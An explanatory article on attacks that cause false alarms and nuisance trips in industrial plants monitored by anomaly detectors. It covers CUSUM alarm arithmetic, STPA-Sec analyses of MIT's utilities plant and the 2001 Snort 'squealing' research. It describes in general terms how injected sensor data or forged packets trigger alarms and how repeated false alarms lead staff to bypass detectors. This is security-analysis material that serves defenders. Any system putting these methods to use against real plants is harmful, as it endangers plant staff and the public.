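# Induced false alarms and nuisance trips as attacks on industrial plants with machine-learning detectors

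## How an anomaly detector raises an alarm and how an alarm stops a plant

Computers control refineries, chemical works, power stations and water-treatment works by reading sensors and operating valves, pumps and breakers. Many of these plants also run an anomaly detector, software that learns or models the plant's normal behaviour and flags readings that depart from it. Engineers first built these detectors to catch failing equipment. Security researchers later used them to catch intruders, reasoning that even an attacker who hides malicious code must eventually disturb the physical process.

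Much of the research on attacking these detectors is about evading them. An attacker can also deliberately cause a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when the condition it should signal is absent. This is called an induced false alarm. The harm it does depends largely on what the plant has connected to the alarm.

### Control loops, alarms and trips

In a continuous process plant, material flows in and product flows out around the clock, and the staff try to hold temperatures, pressures and levels near fixed values, mostly through control loops. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) divides a loop into four parts: the physical process, the sensors that measure it, a controller that turns measurements into commands, and actuators, such as valves and pumps, that carry out the commands. Operators watch and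 adjust the process through screens, and a database called the historian stores the readings (Cary and Cebul, 2020, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*).

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, by Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, uses a simulated chemical reactor in which two gases react to form a liquid. The pressure is normally 2,700 kilopascals, and above 3,000 the vessel may explode or suffer damage. One control loop adjusts a purge valve to hold the pressure steady, while others control the feeds and the production rate. Purging wastes raw material, so the reactor is cheapest to run close to the pressure limit.

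Controllers fail, so engineers add further layers of protection. Prasad Goteti, a safety engineer at the automation company Honeywell, gives a small example in his training slides, *SAFETY LIFE CYCLE PER IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020). An ordinary controller holds a vessel at 3 bar, and the vessel can withstand 5 bar. The layers between those two pressures are as follows.

| Pressure | What happens | Who or what acts |
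|---|---|---|
| 3.5 bar | High-pressure alarm | An operator |
| 3.75 bar | Trip: a shut-off valve closes | The safety instrumented system |
| 4.0 bar | Relief valve opens | A mechanical device |

The alarm at 3.5 bar only alerts an operator, who has to assess the problem and respond. A trip stops equipment or disconnects a line to protect it, either automatically or on someone's order. The trip at 3.75 bar is automatic and belongs to the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that brings a plant to a safe state when readings pass set limits.

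Goteti assumes that the ordinary controller fails once in ten years, and that the trip and the relief valve each fail once in a hundred demands. Multiplying the three gives one rupture in 100,000 years. The calculation leaves out the alarm because it sits in the same controller whose failure starts the accident. In Goteti's general figures, people are also much less reliable than hardware. An operator's response to an alarm fails about one time in ten, and a person under stress fails at least half the time.

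The trip in this example is designed to favour stopping the vessel. The shut-off valve closes when it loses power. If the pressure sensor fails, a timer starts, and the valve closes unless someone repairs the sensor before the time runs out. A failed sensor can therefore stop the vessel while the pressure is a normal 3 bar. That would be a nuisance trip, also called a spurious trip, which is a trip when no dangerous condition exists. The design allows some nuisance trips in order never to miss a real demand.

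An anomaly detector is usually separate from these layers. In the general architecture that Urbina and colleagues describe, it receives the same measurements and commands as the controller and outputs an alert, with an automatic response as an optional addition. Its alarm can therefore stop a plant either because someone has connected it to an automatic response or because a person believes it and orders a shutdown.

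### From a prediction to an alarm

Most detectors of this kind repeat the same few operations at every reading, starting with a prediction. A simple model predicts each measurement as a weighted sum of the last several, using weights learned from past data. A better model also uses the controller's commands. For example, if the controller has just opened an inlet valve, the level in the tank should rise. Some neural networks also forecast the next reading, while others, called autoencoders, compress the current set of readings and try to rebuild it, which works well only for patterns like those in the training data.

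The detector then subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The difference is the residual:

r = measured value − predicted value

No model is perfect and every sensor is a little noisy, so the residual is rarely zero even on a quiet day. The detector needs a rule for when it has become too large. The plainest rule raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold. It catches sudden jumps and misses small errors that persist. Many designs therefore accumulate the error over time, and a common way to do so is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. In the form that both Urbina and colleagues and Cárdenas and colleagues use, the running total S starts at zero, and after each reading k it becomes

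S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − δ)

The allowance δ, which is subtracted from the size of the residual, is slightly larger than that size's average in normal operation, so the running total S keeps falling back to zero. When the size of the residual stays above δ for a while, S climbs, and the detector raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold τ. In the version of Urbina and colleagues, S then returns to zero.

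Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts a steady water level of 50.0 centimetres, that δ is 1.0 and that τ is 4.0.

| Second | Measured level (cm) | Size of residual | Residual minus δ | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 2.3 | +1.3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 51.9 | 1.9 | +0.9 | 4.4 (alarm) |

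CUSUM raises an alarm at the sixth second, after four modest errors in a row, whereas a single-reading test with a threshold of 3 centimetres would not have raised one at all. The calculation is the same whether the water really rose by 2 centimetres or someone added 2 centimetres to the sensor's signal. Four seconds of false data injection, which means replacing true measurements with false ones on their way to a controller, relay or detector, would therefore be enough to trigger this alarm.

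Engineers choose δ and τ mostly by observing the plant, or a simulation of it, when nothing is wrong. Cárdenas and colleagues ran their simulated reactor 10,000 times without an attack to find the typical residual, and set δ for the pressure sensor at 4.1. When they tried a range of thresholds, the number of false alarms fell exponentially as τ rose, while the time needed to detect an attack grew linearly. They chose a τ of 10,000 for pressure, which gave no false alarms in their simulations and still caught non-stealthy attacks within a couple of hours. That delay was acceptable because an attack needed at least ten hours to push this reactor to an unsafe pressure. A process that could become unsafe within a couple of hours would need a faster detector.

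### Why most alarms are false before any attacker arrives

A detector that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If it wrongly flags normal operation 0.1% of the time, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. No plant could run for long with such a detector connected straight to a trip. Engineers would have to raise the threshold, make the detector decide less often, or require several channels to agree before a trip (voting).

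Making decisions less often greatly reduces the number of false alarms. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested eleven detectors at one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. Blakely does not settle how many a control room can tolerate, though industry guidelines on alarm rates exist. The false-positive rate also only roughly indicates the number of interruptions, because false flags may come in bunches that an operator experiences as one event, and some detectors score a whole window of readings at once.

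The next question is how many alarms are real, and the answer depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Take the detector that decides every second, and suppose that its plant suffers one attack a year, lasting ten minutes. The year contains about 31.5 million decisions, of which 600 fall within the attack. If the detector flags 90% of those, it produces 540 true alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it also produces about 31,500 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

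540 ÷ (540 + 31,535) ≈ 1.7%

or about one in 60. Even this flatters the detector from the operator's point of view, because all 540 true alarms arrive within the same ten minutes. On the other 364 days every alarm is false.

A detection rate of 90% may also be generous. On data from a real sodium test loop, at a 0.1% false-positive rate and a moderate severity of disturbance, the better of Blakely's two neural detectors never flagged more than 12% of the disturbed readings. Both did far better on a simulated chemical plant, where the better one flagged at least 90% of the disturbed readings for two of seven disturbances. Modelling can still work on the real loop, where older statistical methods flagged every disturbed reading for seven of the nine disturbances. But at a detection rate of 10%, only about one alarm in 530 in the example would be real.

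The same arithmetic applies to detectors that watch network traffic instead of pressures and levels. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) evaluates a detector for attacks that swamp industrial networks with traffic. When the permitted false-positive rate was 1% and one connection in a thousand belonged to an attack, only 14% of its alerts on one public dataset were real. At 340 decisions a second, it would have raised about 7,400 false alerts an hour. Lowering the permitted rate to 0.1% cut that number to 313, and the rate mattered far more than which model was used.

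The staff already expect most alarms to be false, so if an attacker adds a few more, they will not look like an attack.

### What an attacker gains from a false alarm

Triggering a detector's alarm is much easier than hiding an attack from it. To stay hidden, an attacker has to push the process somewhere harmful while keeping the residual, or its running total, below the threshold. Urbina and colleagues showed on a water-treatment testbed how tight that constraint can be. An attacker who stayed under a CUSUM threshold could shift the tank level so little that the tank never overflowed. When the researchers instead reported a level of 0.1 metres for a tank that stood at 0.5, the residual immediately exceeded the threshold. They considered such crude attacks a poor test of a detector, since any detector would catch them, but a crude attack is enough for someone who wants to cause an alarm.

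A plant also has to trade off its defences against the two kinds of attack, because a lower alarm threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide but easier to induce a false alarm.

The alarm in that demonstration was genuine, because the false reading also reached the controller, which started a pump and made the water rise. To induce only a false alarm, an attacker has to feed the false value to the detector alone or choose one that the controller will tolerate. Strictly speaking, a detector meant to catch tampering is still right to fire when someone tampers with a sensor. But the alarm is false as a report about the process, and the operator who checks the tank will judge it that way.

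An attacker may want to cause an unneeded shutdown. One or a few alarms are enough if they trigger an automatic response or persuade someone to order a stop. An attacker who can falsify the readings of the safety instrumented system may not need the anomaly detector. The loss is immediate and visible because the plant stops making its product. Whether the trip also reduces safety depends on the circumstances. Security analysts ask whether it is an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in its particular context.

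A more patient attacker may want operators to stop responding to alarms. This attack leaves the plant running and requires many alarms. They might come all at once, as an alarm flood, which is more alarms in a short time than an operator can handle. Or they might come steadily for weeks and cause alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after many alarms that needed no action. Cary and Cebul expect defenders to either start ignoring the detector or turn down its sensitivity. A later, harmful attack then needs no disguise, because operators may not respond even when the detector correctly raises an alarm. The research organisation MITRE lists a general version of this technique, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry describes junk inputs that increase the number of detections and waste analysts' time.

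The attacker's remaining aim is to get the detector disabled. Staff who have lost patience with false alarms may apply a bypass, which means deliberately disabling an alarm, detector or trip. Another catalogue entry, MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, describes a similar attack, in which bad inputs reduce confidence in a system until its owner goes back to doing the work by hand. A bypass removes the detector for every later attack, including attacks by other intruders. Staff may instead raise the threshold τ, which weakens the detector without disabling it. In the reactor studied by Cárdenas and colleagues, detection time grew in proportion to τ, so every increase made in response to false alarms gives a later attacker more time.

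### Documented incidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of an attacker deliberately using false alarms against a learned detector in an industrial plant. In the nearest case, described in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025), someone manipulated an automated tank gauge at a Canadian oil and gas company and triggered false alarms. The Centre's alert mentions no learned detector or shutdown, and it does not say whether the alarms were the purpose or a by-product. The two MITRE entries name no incident.

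Attackers have also stopped equipment unintentionally. Cary and Cebul cite a reported case from 2014 in which Havex, a family of malware that gathers information about industrial networks, was detected because it triggered an emergency shutdown. Other attackers target equipment directly, without using alarms. McLaughlin (2026), in *A new cold war*, describes attacks on the controllers of industrial refrigerators, including one in October 2026 that defrosted refrigerators in French supermarkets.

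The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such attack has occurred. After a successful attack, operators would see an alarm, an inspection that found nothing and perhaps someone raising the detector's threshold afterwards. Ordinary false alarms leave the same traces, and plants have little reason to publish them.

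## Classifying an unneeded trip: the security analysis of MIT's central utilities plant

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find ways a system could cause harm, even when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it and, with William Young, proposed a security version called STPA-Sec in 2014. Shaharyar Khan and Stuart Madnick, also of MIT, later applied STPA-Sec to the plant that supplies their campus with electricity, steam and chilled water. The method has a clear way to classify a nuisance trip, but their published analyses show how easily an analyst can leave one out.

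### The four steps of STPA-Sec

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the steps, which are the same for safety and security. First, the system's stakeholders list the losses they will not accept. A loss may be a death, a damaged machine, or a failure to carry out a mission such as generating power. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which the plant's engineers cannot control.

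Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands running down and feedback running up. It includes operators and managers as well as machines. Every controller works from a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process, which feedback keeps up to date.

Third, the analyst looks for contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes.

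| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not providing it causes a hazard | The brakes do not come on after landing |
| Providing it causes a hazard | The brakes come on during a normal take-off |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The brakes come on too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

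The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. Whether an action is unsafe depends on context, since braking is dangerous on take-off and necessary on landing. Engineers would not have included an action that was dangerous in every context. "Unsafe" here refers only to the hazards on the analyst's own list, which Leveson and Thomas allow to cover a lost mission or poor performance as well as injury.

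Fourth, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe control action or why a correct action would fail to take effect. The analyst considers attackers mainly at this step, by asking whether an adversary could have caused the false feedback or flawed rule that a scenario depends on.

### The turbine and the chillers

Khan (2019), in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, identifies the plant as MIT's. The later articles call it an archetypal industrial facility, but they evidently describe the same plant. A 21-megawatt gas turbine drives a generator that meets about 60% of the electricity demand, and the local utility supplies the rest. The turbine's waste heat makes steam, which heats buildings and drives six chillers. Eight more chillers run on electricity. The analyses were all done on paper, without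 attacking the plant, and none of the controllers in them is a learned detector.

Khan and Madnick, in *Cybersafety* (2022), trace the control of the electrical system from management down through engineers and operators to the devices. The devices include protective relays, which open circuit breakers to isolate equipment, and an automatic voltage regulator, which sets the generator's voltage by adjusting the current in its rotor. They analyse the regulator most closely and describe twelve unsafe control actions. Several push the voltage too high for the generator's frequency, which overheats the iron core. A typical generator can withstand full rotor current with no load for about 12 seconds before damage begins.

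In the first of their scenarios for this overheating, an attacker falsifies the voltage reading, and the regulator, working as designed, ruins the machine. In others, the attacker falsifies the reported position of the generator's breaker, or uses a contractor's legitimate access to change the regulator's program. In another, false readings convince the operator that the regulator is malfunctioning, the operator permits a manual override, and the attacker uses it. Khan and Madnick partly blame managers who care most about keeping the plant running, because that priority discourages an operator from taking the problem to an engineer.

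The analysts propose an independent voltage reading for the operator, paper copies of procedures and tighter rules for contractors. They also found that the plant had no relay to protect against this kind of overheating. Such a relay costs about $6,000, while the turbine and generator cost about $11 million.

*Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020) analyzes the chillers separately. The two losses it lists are physical damage to critical equipment and being unable to provide chilled water. There are three main hazards. The chiller system may run outside its limits of temperature, pressure, load or flow, or it may perform operations in the wrong order or at the wrong time.

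Khan and Madnick then examine one control action, the command to increase the compressor's speed, and find ten ways it can be unsafe. For example, if the compressor speeds up before its lubricating oil is ready, it can destroy itself within minutes. It can also shake its bearings to pieces if it stays at certain critical speeds. An attacker could cause this by reprogramming the motor's drive, which normally skips those speeds. The proposed constraints forbid drives that accept such changes over a network. They also require that the operator have an independent reading of the compressor's speed, and that the compressor undergo an emergency shutdown if the readings disagree.

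### Where trips appear in the analyses

Most of the trips in this work are ones that were needed but did not happen. One of the regulator's twelve unsafe control actions involves a generator that loses all its rotor current while its breaker stays closed. The rotor overheats and may strike the stationary part of the machine. In one of Khan's turbine scenarios, an attacker reprograms the protection system so that it does not cut off the fuel when the turbine gets too hot.

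Khan's first turbine scenario begins with an unneeded trip. The turbine is feeding the grid when the generator's breaker trips by accident. Without its load, the turbine will speed up unless the fuel supply drops. Instead, the turbine controller opens the gas valve, and because someone has disabled the protection system, the turbine tears itself apart. The analysis classifies the opening of the gas valve as the unsafe control action and the breaker trip only as its context. In another scenario, the attacker alters the shutdown sequence so that the gas valve opens after the flame has gone out, and the gas that collects explodes.

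Restarting after an unneeded trip can also be dangerous, because the breaker has to close again. Khan's (2019) thesis on the same plant, *Using a system-theoretic approach to identify cyber-vulnerabilities and mitigations*, includes closing a breaker out of step with the grid among the actions that could do permanent damage.

The chiller tables have a clearer gap. They list emergency shutdown as a duty of both the operator and the chiller controller, but all ten unsafe control actions concern compressor speed. None covers an unneeded shutdown or a failure to shut down when needed. Khan and Madnick chose a small subset to demonstrate the method, so the omission does not mean they thought an unneeded shutdown harmless.

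Still, their list of hazards has no obvious place for an unneeded trip. Every hazard on it describes a chiller system that is operating badly, not a chiller that has stopped. The closest is a load beyond the system's capacity, which could arise if one chiller tripped on a hot day and the others had to carry its load. Leveson and Thomas treat an important unsafe action that leads to no listed hazard as a sign that the list is incomplete. In *Cybersafety*, Khan and Madnick derive hazards by inverting the plant's critical functions, which would supply the missing entry: the plant does not deliver chilled water when the campus needs it.

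The gap matters because one of the proposed defences creates an opportunity for the attack. If the operator must shut down whenever two speed readings disagree, an attacker can cause a shutdown by making them disagree. Khan and Madnick already assume an attacker who can falsify the operator's display. That attacker could show a false speed without tampering with the compressor, and an operator following the procedure would stop a healthy machine.

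### When an unneeded trip counts as unsafe

A trip given when nothing is wrong belongs to the type "providing the action causes a hazard", but it is unsafe only if the analyst can name a context in which stopping leads to a listed hazard. For example, opening a loaded generator's breaker while gas keeps flowing can lead to overspeed. An orderly stop of a spare chiller on a cold night probably leads to no hazard.

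An ordinary nuisance trip falls between these cases, since the equipment stops safely but the plant loses some hours of production. It is an unsafe control action if the stakeholders listed lost production as a loss at the start of the analysis, but not if they listed only injury and damage.

Analysts often list lost production as a loss. In a case study of a reactor's trip system, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes loss of power generation and treats a plant that cannot generate enough power as a hazard. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* has an exercise on a chemical reactor that lists economic loss alongside death from toxic exposure and counts being unable to make the product as a hazard. Two analysts could therefore classify the same nuisance trip differently while both following the method correctly. Readers who see a trip called "unsafe" in such an analysis should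 check whether it endangers people or only costs money.

### An illustration: a learned detector that can trip the turbine

Suppose a plant like MIT's added an anomaly detector to its gas turbine. The detector learns the normal pattern of speed, exhaust temperature and gas flow. When readings depart too far from that pattern, it can trip the turbine by closing the gas valve and opening the generator's breaker. Khan and Madnick's work does not include such a detector, and the analysis below is invented.

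The losses are:

- L-1: death or injury.
- L-2: damage to the turbine, the generator or other major equipment.
- L-3: loss of electricity, steam or chilled water to the campus.

The hazards are:

- H-1: the turbine runs beyond its limits of speed or temperature (leads to L-1, L-2 and L-3).
- H-2: unburned gas collects inside the turbine (leads to L-1, L-2 and L-3).
- H-3: the plant cannot meet the campus's demand (leads to L-3).

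The unsafe control actions cover the detector's trip and the operator's power to bypass it.

| Label | Unsafe control action | Type | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | The detector does not trip the turbine when the turbine exceeds a limit | Not provided | H-1 |
| U-2 | The detector trips the turbine while it is within its limits and the campus needs its output | Provided | H-3 |
| U-3 | The detector opens the breaker before it closes the gas valve, while the turbine is under load | Out of order | H-1 |
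| U-4 | The detector trips the turbine after it has been over a limit for longer than it can withstand | Too late | H-1 |
| U-5 | The detector withdraws its trip after the flame has gone out, while the turbine controller is still calling for gas | Stopped too soon | H-2 |
| U-6 | The operator bypasses the detector's trip while the turbine is running and no other device covers the same danger | Provided | H-1 |
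| U-7 | The operator leaves a bypass in place after restarting the turbine | Lasts too long | H-1 |

U-2 is the nuisance trip. It leads only to H-3, which leads only to L-3, the loss of supply, so removing L-3 from the list would also remove U-2. U-3 would stay, because a trip in the wrong order endangers the turbine whether or not the trip was needed. Leveson and Thomas would keep U-2 even though the campus can buy more electricity from the utility, because their method considers the worst case, in which the utility connection may not be enough.

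The next step is to explain how U-2 could happen. In one scenario, the attacker falsifies feedback by altering measurements on their way to the detector, but cannot tamper with the turbine itself. The exhaust temperature is normal, but the attacker adds an error to the reported value, which pushes the residual over the threshold. The detector then trips the turbine, with every device working as designed.

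In a second scenario, the readings are accurate but the process model the detector learned in training is wrong. If engineers trained it on winter data, it may treat normal readings on a hot afternoon as a fault. An attacker with access to the training data could create such a gap by deleting the summer records. Another attacker might find an existing gap and move the plant towards those conditions with set-points that look ordinary. Khan and Madnick allow for a similar flaw in the voltage regulator, whose process model may be out of date because the process has changed.

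An unneeded trip may also occur without involving the detector. Leveson and Thomas include cases in which a device responds as if a controller had sent a command when the controller had not. An attacker who can send a trip command straight to the breaker can stop the turbine without deceiving the detector, so improving the detector would not prevent the attack.

### How an unneeded trip leads to a missing one

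The more dangerous scenario has two stages. In the first, the attacker induces several nuisance trips over a few weeks. After each one, the staff inspect the turbine, find nothing wrong and restart it. The operators and their managers come to believe the detector is faulty, so their process model is now false. With the campus losing supply and managers wanting the turbine running, an operator bypasses the detector's trip. In the second stage, the turbine actually exceeds a limit, by chance or because the attacker pushes it there, and no trip stops it.

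The failure in the second stage depends on how the staff responded to the first. If they switched the detector off, it does not give the trip command (U-1). If they raised its threshold, the trip may come too late (U-4). If they blocked only its output, the detector gives the correct command but it never reaches the gas valve, which STPA treats as a correct action that fails to take effect. These failures need different safeguards, so an analyst who writes only "detector disabled" will miss some of them.

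This scenario closely resembles the one in which false readings persuade an operator to override the voltage regulator. In both, the attacker deceives a person into removing a working control. Leveson and Thomas describe the same unsafe action without an attacker, in which a flight crew powers off a healthy braking computer when the aircraft needs its anti-skid function. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives separate evidence that people bypass protection. At the Bhopal chemical plant, economic pressure was one reason some protective features, such as refrigeration, were off. That case involved no attacker or learned detector, and Leveson does not attribute any of it to false alarms.

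The two-stage scenario also weakens the case for leaving lost production off the list. An analyst who cares only about injury and damage would not list U-2, but should still ask why an operator would bypass the trip. Repeated nuisance trips are an obvious reason, so the analyst would still have to consider lost production as a cause of lost safety.

### What a failure-rate view records

Many safety engineers would handle these events with failure rates instead. Leveson and Thomas describe the traditional approach as dividing a system into components, estimating how often each one fails, and combining the results. A trip system can fail either by missing a real demand, which counts against safety, or by tripping without need, which counts against reliability and interrupts production.

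Goteti's pressure vessel, with its one rupture in 100,000 years, shows what this division can hide. That figure assumes that the trip fails once in a hundred demands. Now suppose that nuisance trips lead the staff to bypass the trip for 5% of the year, or about 18 days. The chance that the trip is unavailable becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06

which is six times the original figure, and the expected time between ruptures falls to about 17,000 years. A careful engineer can include the time spent in bypass, and the calculation then works well for accidents. But if one person counts nuisance trips for the production department and another calculates the risk of rupture, neither may notice that the first number affects the second.

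The calculation also assumes that a demand is no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. But an attacker can wait for the bypass and then cause the over-pressure, when the trip is certain to fail and only the relief valve is left. Leveson and Thomas make a related objection to failure rates in general, arguing that the method requires random events and that neither software nor people behave randomly in the required sense.

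STPA-Sec has the opposite weakness, because it does not account for how often trips occur. In the illustration, U-2 is the same row whether the detector trips the turbine once in ten years or once a week, yet staff would probably tolerate the first rate and might well bypass the detector at the second. An analyst can use the method to identify how nuisance trips lead to a missing trip, but not to estimate how many nuisance trips it takes. An engineer needs to know the rate to set the detector's threshold.

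### The case for the method in process plants, and the objections

STPA is common in aviation, defence and the car industry but less common in process plants. Leveson argues that process plants need it because the tools they usually use are 50 to 70 years old and assume accidents come from failed components. Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which involved neither an attacker nor a machine-learning detector.

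Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance, and the liquid they used to warm it reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the path to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

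The liquid level really was too high, so the closure was not a nuisance action. It still caused a hazard, in a context that the designers had not foreseen. The protection system worked as designed, so a count of its failures would not include this event.

For a direct comparison, Leveson cites a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team had examined the system with HAZOP, the industry's standard method, in which specialists work through possible deviations from the intended operating conditions. The team produced 436 actions but missed that a gas supply valve had to close when another unit tripped, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the problem with less than half the people and time.

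This is useful evidence, particularly because the danger lay in what the rest of the plant did during a trip. But it is a single case, and the choice favoured STPA because the researchers picked a system in which HAZOP had already missed something. Leveson, who created the theory behind STPA, acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons in process plants and that the relative costs need more study.

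The MIT work suggests that this kind of analysis can take considerable effort. In the presentation, Khan covers one control action of one controller and invites the audience to imagine repeating the analysis for all the others. In *Protecting Chiller Systems from Cyberattack Using a Systems Thinking Approach*, Khan and Madnick (2022) extend the chiller analysis to cover security duties and insecure actions, such as an operator downloading a malicious file. They concede that, unlike methods based on risk scores, their method does not rank the scenarios by priority.

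The quality of an analysis also depends heavily on the analysts. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes teaching the method to 59 members of the nuclear regulator's staff. The participants used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas is a co-author of the handbook and led the investigation, but the staff wrote the list of remaining doubts themselves. They wanted an expert facilitator and practice on a real project before relying on the method. They also said the NRC lacked specific enough criteria to evaluate the results of a hazard analysis or the competence of the people who performed it. Without such criteria, a reviewer could easily approve an analysis that never considers an unneeded trip.

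## Snort, 2001: flooding an intrusion detector with false alarms

The two-stage attack on the turbine has a precedent on ordinary computer networks. In a 2001 test, three researchers at Illinois State University showed that they could set off almost any alarm they chose in Snort, a free program that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. Snort monitored computers rather than an industrial process, and it followed rules people had written by hand instead of learning from data. Other researchers later found related weaknesses in detectors that do learn.

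### How harmless packets set off the alarms

Computers send data across a network in packets, each with a header that gives details such as the sender's and receiver's addresses. Snort compares packets with a list of signatures, short descriptions of known attacks. One signature of the time was meant to catch NetBus, a program that gives an intruder control of someone else's computer. The signature matched any packet that left the network from a particular port with two specific flags in its header. Snort did not check whether the sending machine had NetBus on it.

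Anyone could read Snort's signatures. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss describe a tool for generating custom packets, which they had first used to test routers and firewalls. They used it to create packets that matched Snort's signatures, and recorded whether version 1.6.3 raised the corresponding alarms. The tool reproduced almost all of the signatures, so it could trigger several hundred different alarms, one after another or all at once. They called the technique "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo, and decided not to release the tool.

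The experiment measured only whether the alarms went off. No analysts took part, and the researchers did not try to hide a real intrusion among the false alarms, so their claims about the effect on defenders were predictions. They tested only Snort, but thought it highly likely that many other detectors were vulnerable, including anomaly detectors.

### What an attacker could do with the alarms

The most obvious use was to hide a real attack among false ones. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, had already warned that a clever intruder might distract the security staff by making a detector give false information. By early 2001 at least three other people or groups had built tools like the one at Illinois State. One of these, Stick, could set off 450 alarms in two seconds, each apparently from a random address. An analyst who spent one minute on each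 alarm would need seven and a half hours to clear them. Giovanni, who wrote Stick, argued in *Fun with Packets* that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal load of alarms, which leaves nobody spare for a flood.

A flood of false alarms is also easy to notice. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise Stick and find ways to counter it. They worried more about a few well-chosen false alarms that nobody would recognise as an attack. For example, an attacker can forge the sender's address so that one organisation appears to be attacking another. If the detector can block traffic automatically, the forgery may also cut off an innocent party. Ptacek and Newsham had pointed out that an attacker could turn such countermeasures against the network that relied on them. Giovanni wrote that automatic responses were rare because they could cause a network to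 shut out its own users. A plant's engineers face the same choice when they decide whether to connect a detector to a trip.

Squealing also weakens the detector's records as evidence. Once an outsider can trigger any alarm, someone accused based on those records can plausibly claim that the alarms were faked.

The use of false alarms closest to the turbine scenario takes more patience. The attacker repeatedly causes one kind of harmless activity that raises an alarm. The administrator investigates, finds nothing wrong and reasonably disables the alarm for that activity. The attacker then uses the same activity to break in.

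Patton and colleagues also suggested feeding misleading data to an anomaly detector while it learns what is normal. They did not test this, but machine-learning researchers later studied it extensively.

### Why better signatures would not have helped

The harm a packet does depends on how the receiving machine responds to it. A detector elsewhere on the network receives only the packet, so it has to guess the response. Ptacek and Newsham give the example of a packet with the wrong checksum, a number used to detect errors in transmission. Most machines discard such a packet, but some older ones accept it. A machine that has run out of memory discards even good packets.

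A signature therefore describes what an attack looks like in transit, and a harmless packet can look the same. Adding signatures to catch new attacks also gives an attacker more alarms to set off. The number of new attacks was rising quickly. One security company reported 5 in June 1998 and 77 in June 2000.

In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) ran seven real attacks and probes against a test machine, then sent synthetic packets that matched the corresponding signatures. Snort raised an alarm every time in both cases. They also found a way to hide a serious attack without a flood of false alarms. The version of Snort they tested reported only the first signature that a packet matched, so they got it to report a successful takeover of a machine as miscellaneous activity by adding text that matched a minor signature. The result depended on the order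 in which Snort read its rules.

### Checking the connection

Patton and colleagues proposed that detectors should consider what came before and after a packet. Much internet traffic uses a protocol called TCP, in which two computers exchange a handshake of three short messages before sending data. A packet marked as part of a TCP connection but not preceded by a handshake is probably fake, and the receiving machine will normally ignore it. The researchers also suggested placing sensors inside and outside the firewall, so that a detector could identify supposed replies from inside machines that had come from outside. A detector could also vary its matching method at random, though they expected attackers to adapt.

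Martin Roesch, who wrote Snort, had reached a similar conclusion. In June 2001 he announced on the Snort mailing list a new module that tracked TCP connections, which he had written partly to defeat Stick and a similar tool called Snot. A few weeks earlier, in *Re: Patch for stick*, Roesch (2001) had been sceptical of a rival company's fix. He believed it kept the company's sensor running during the flood but did not add checks on connections, in which case staff would still get the false alarms.

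Mutz and colleagues measured how much the new module helped. They wrote a tool that automatically translated Snort's signatures into packets, and found 949 signatures that it could reliably set off over 100 runs. They then repeated the test with connection tracking switched on.

| Protocol | Signatures set off without tracking | Signatures set off with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 739 | 0 |
| UDP | 130 | 130 |
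| ICMP | 80 | 80 |

Tracking removed 78% of the alarms, but none from the other two protocols, which have no handshake to check. Later versions of Snort do track UDP sessions, according to their *README.stream5*, but they have to infer a session from a series of packets.

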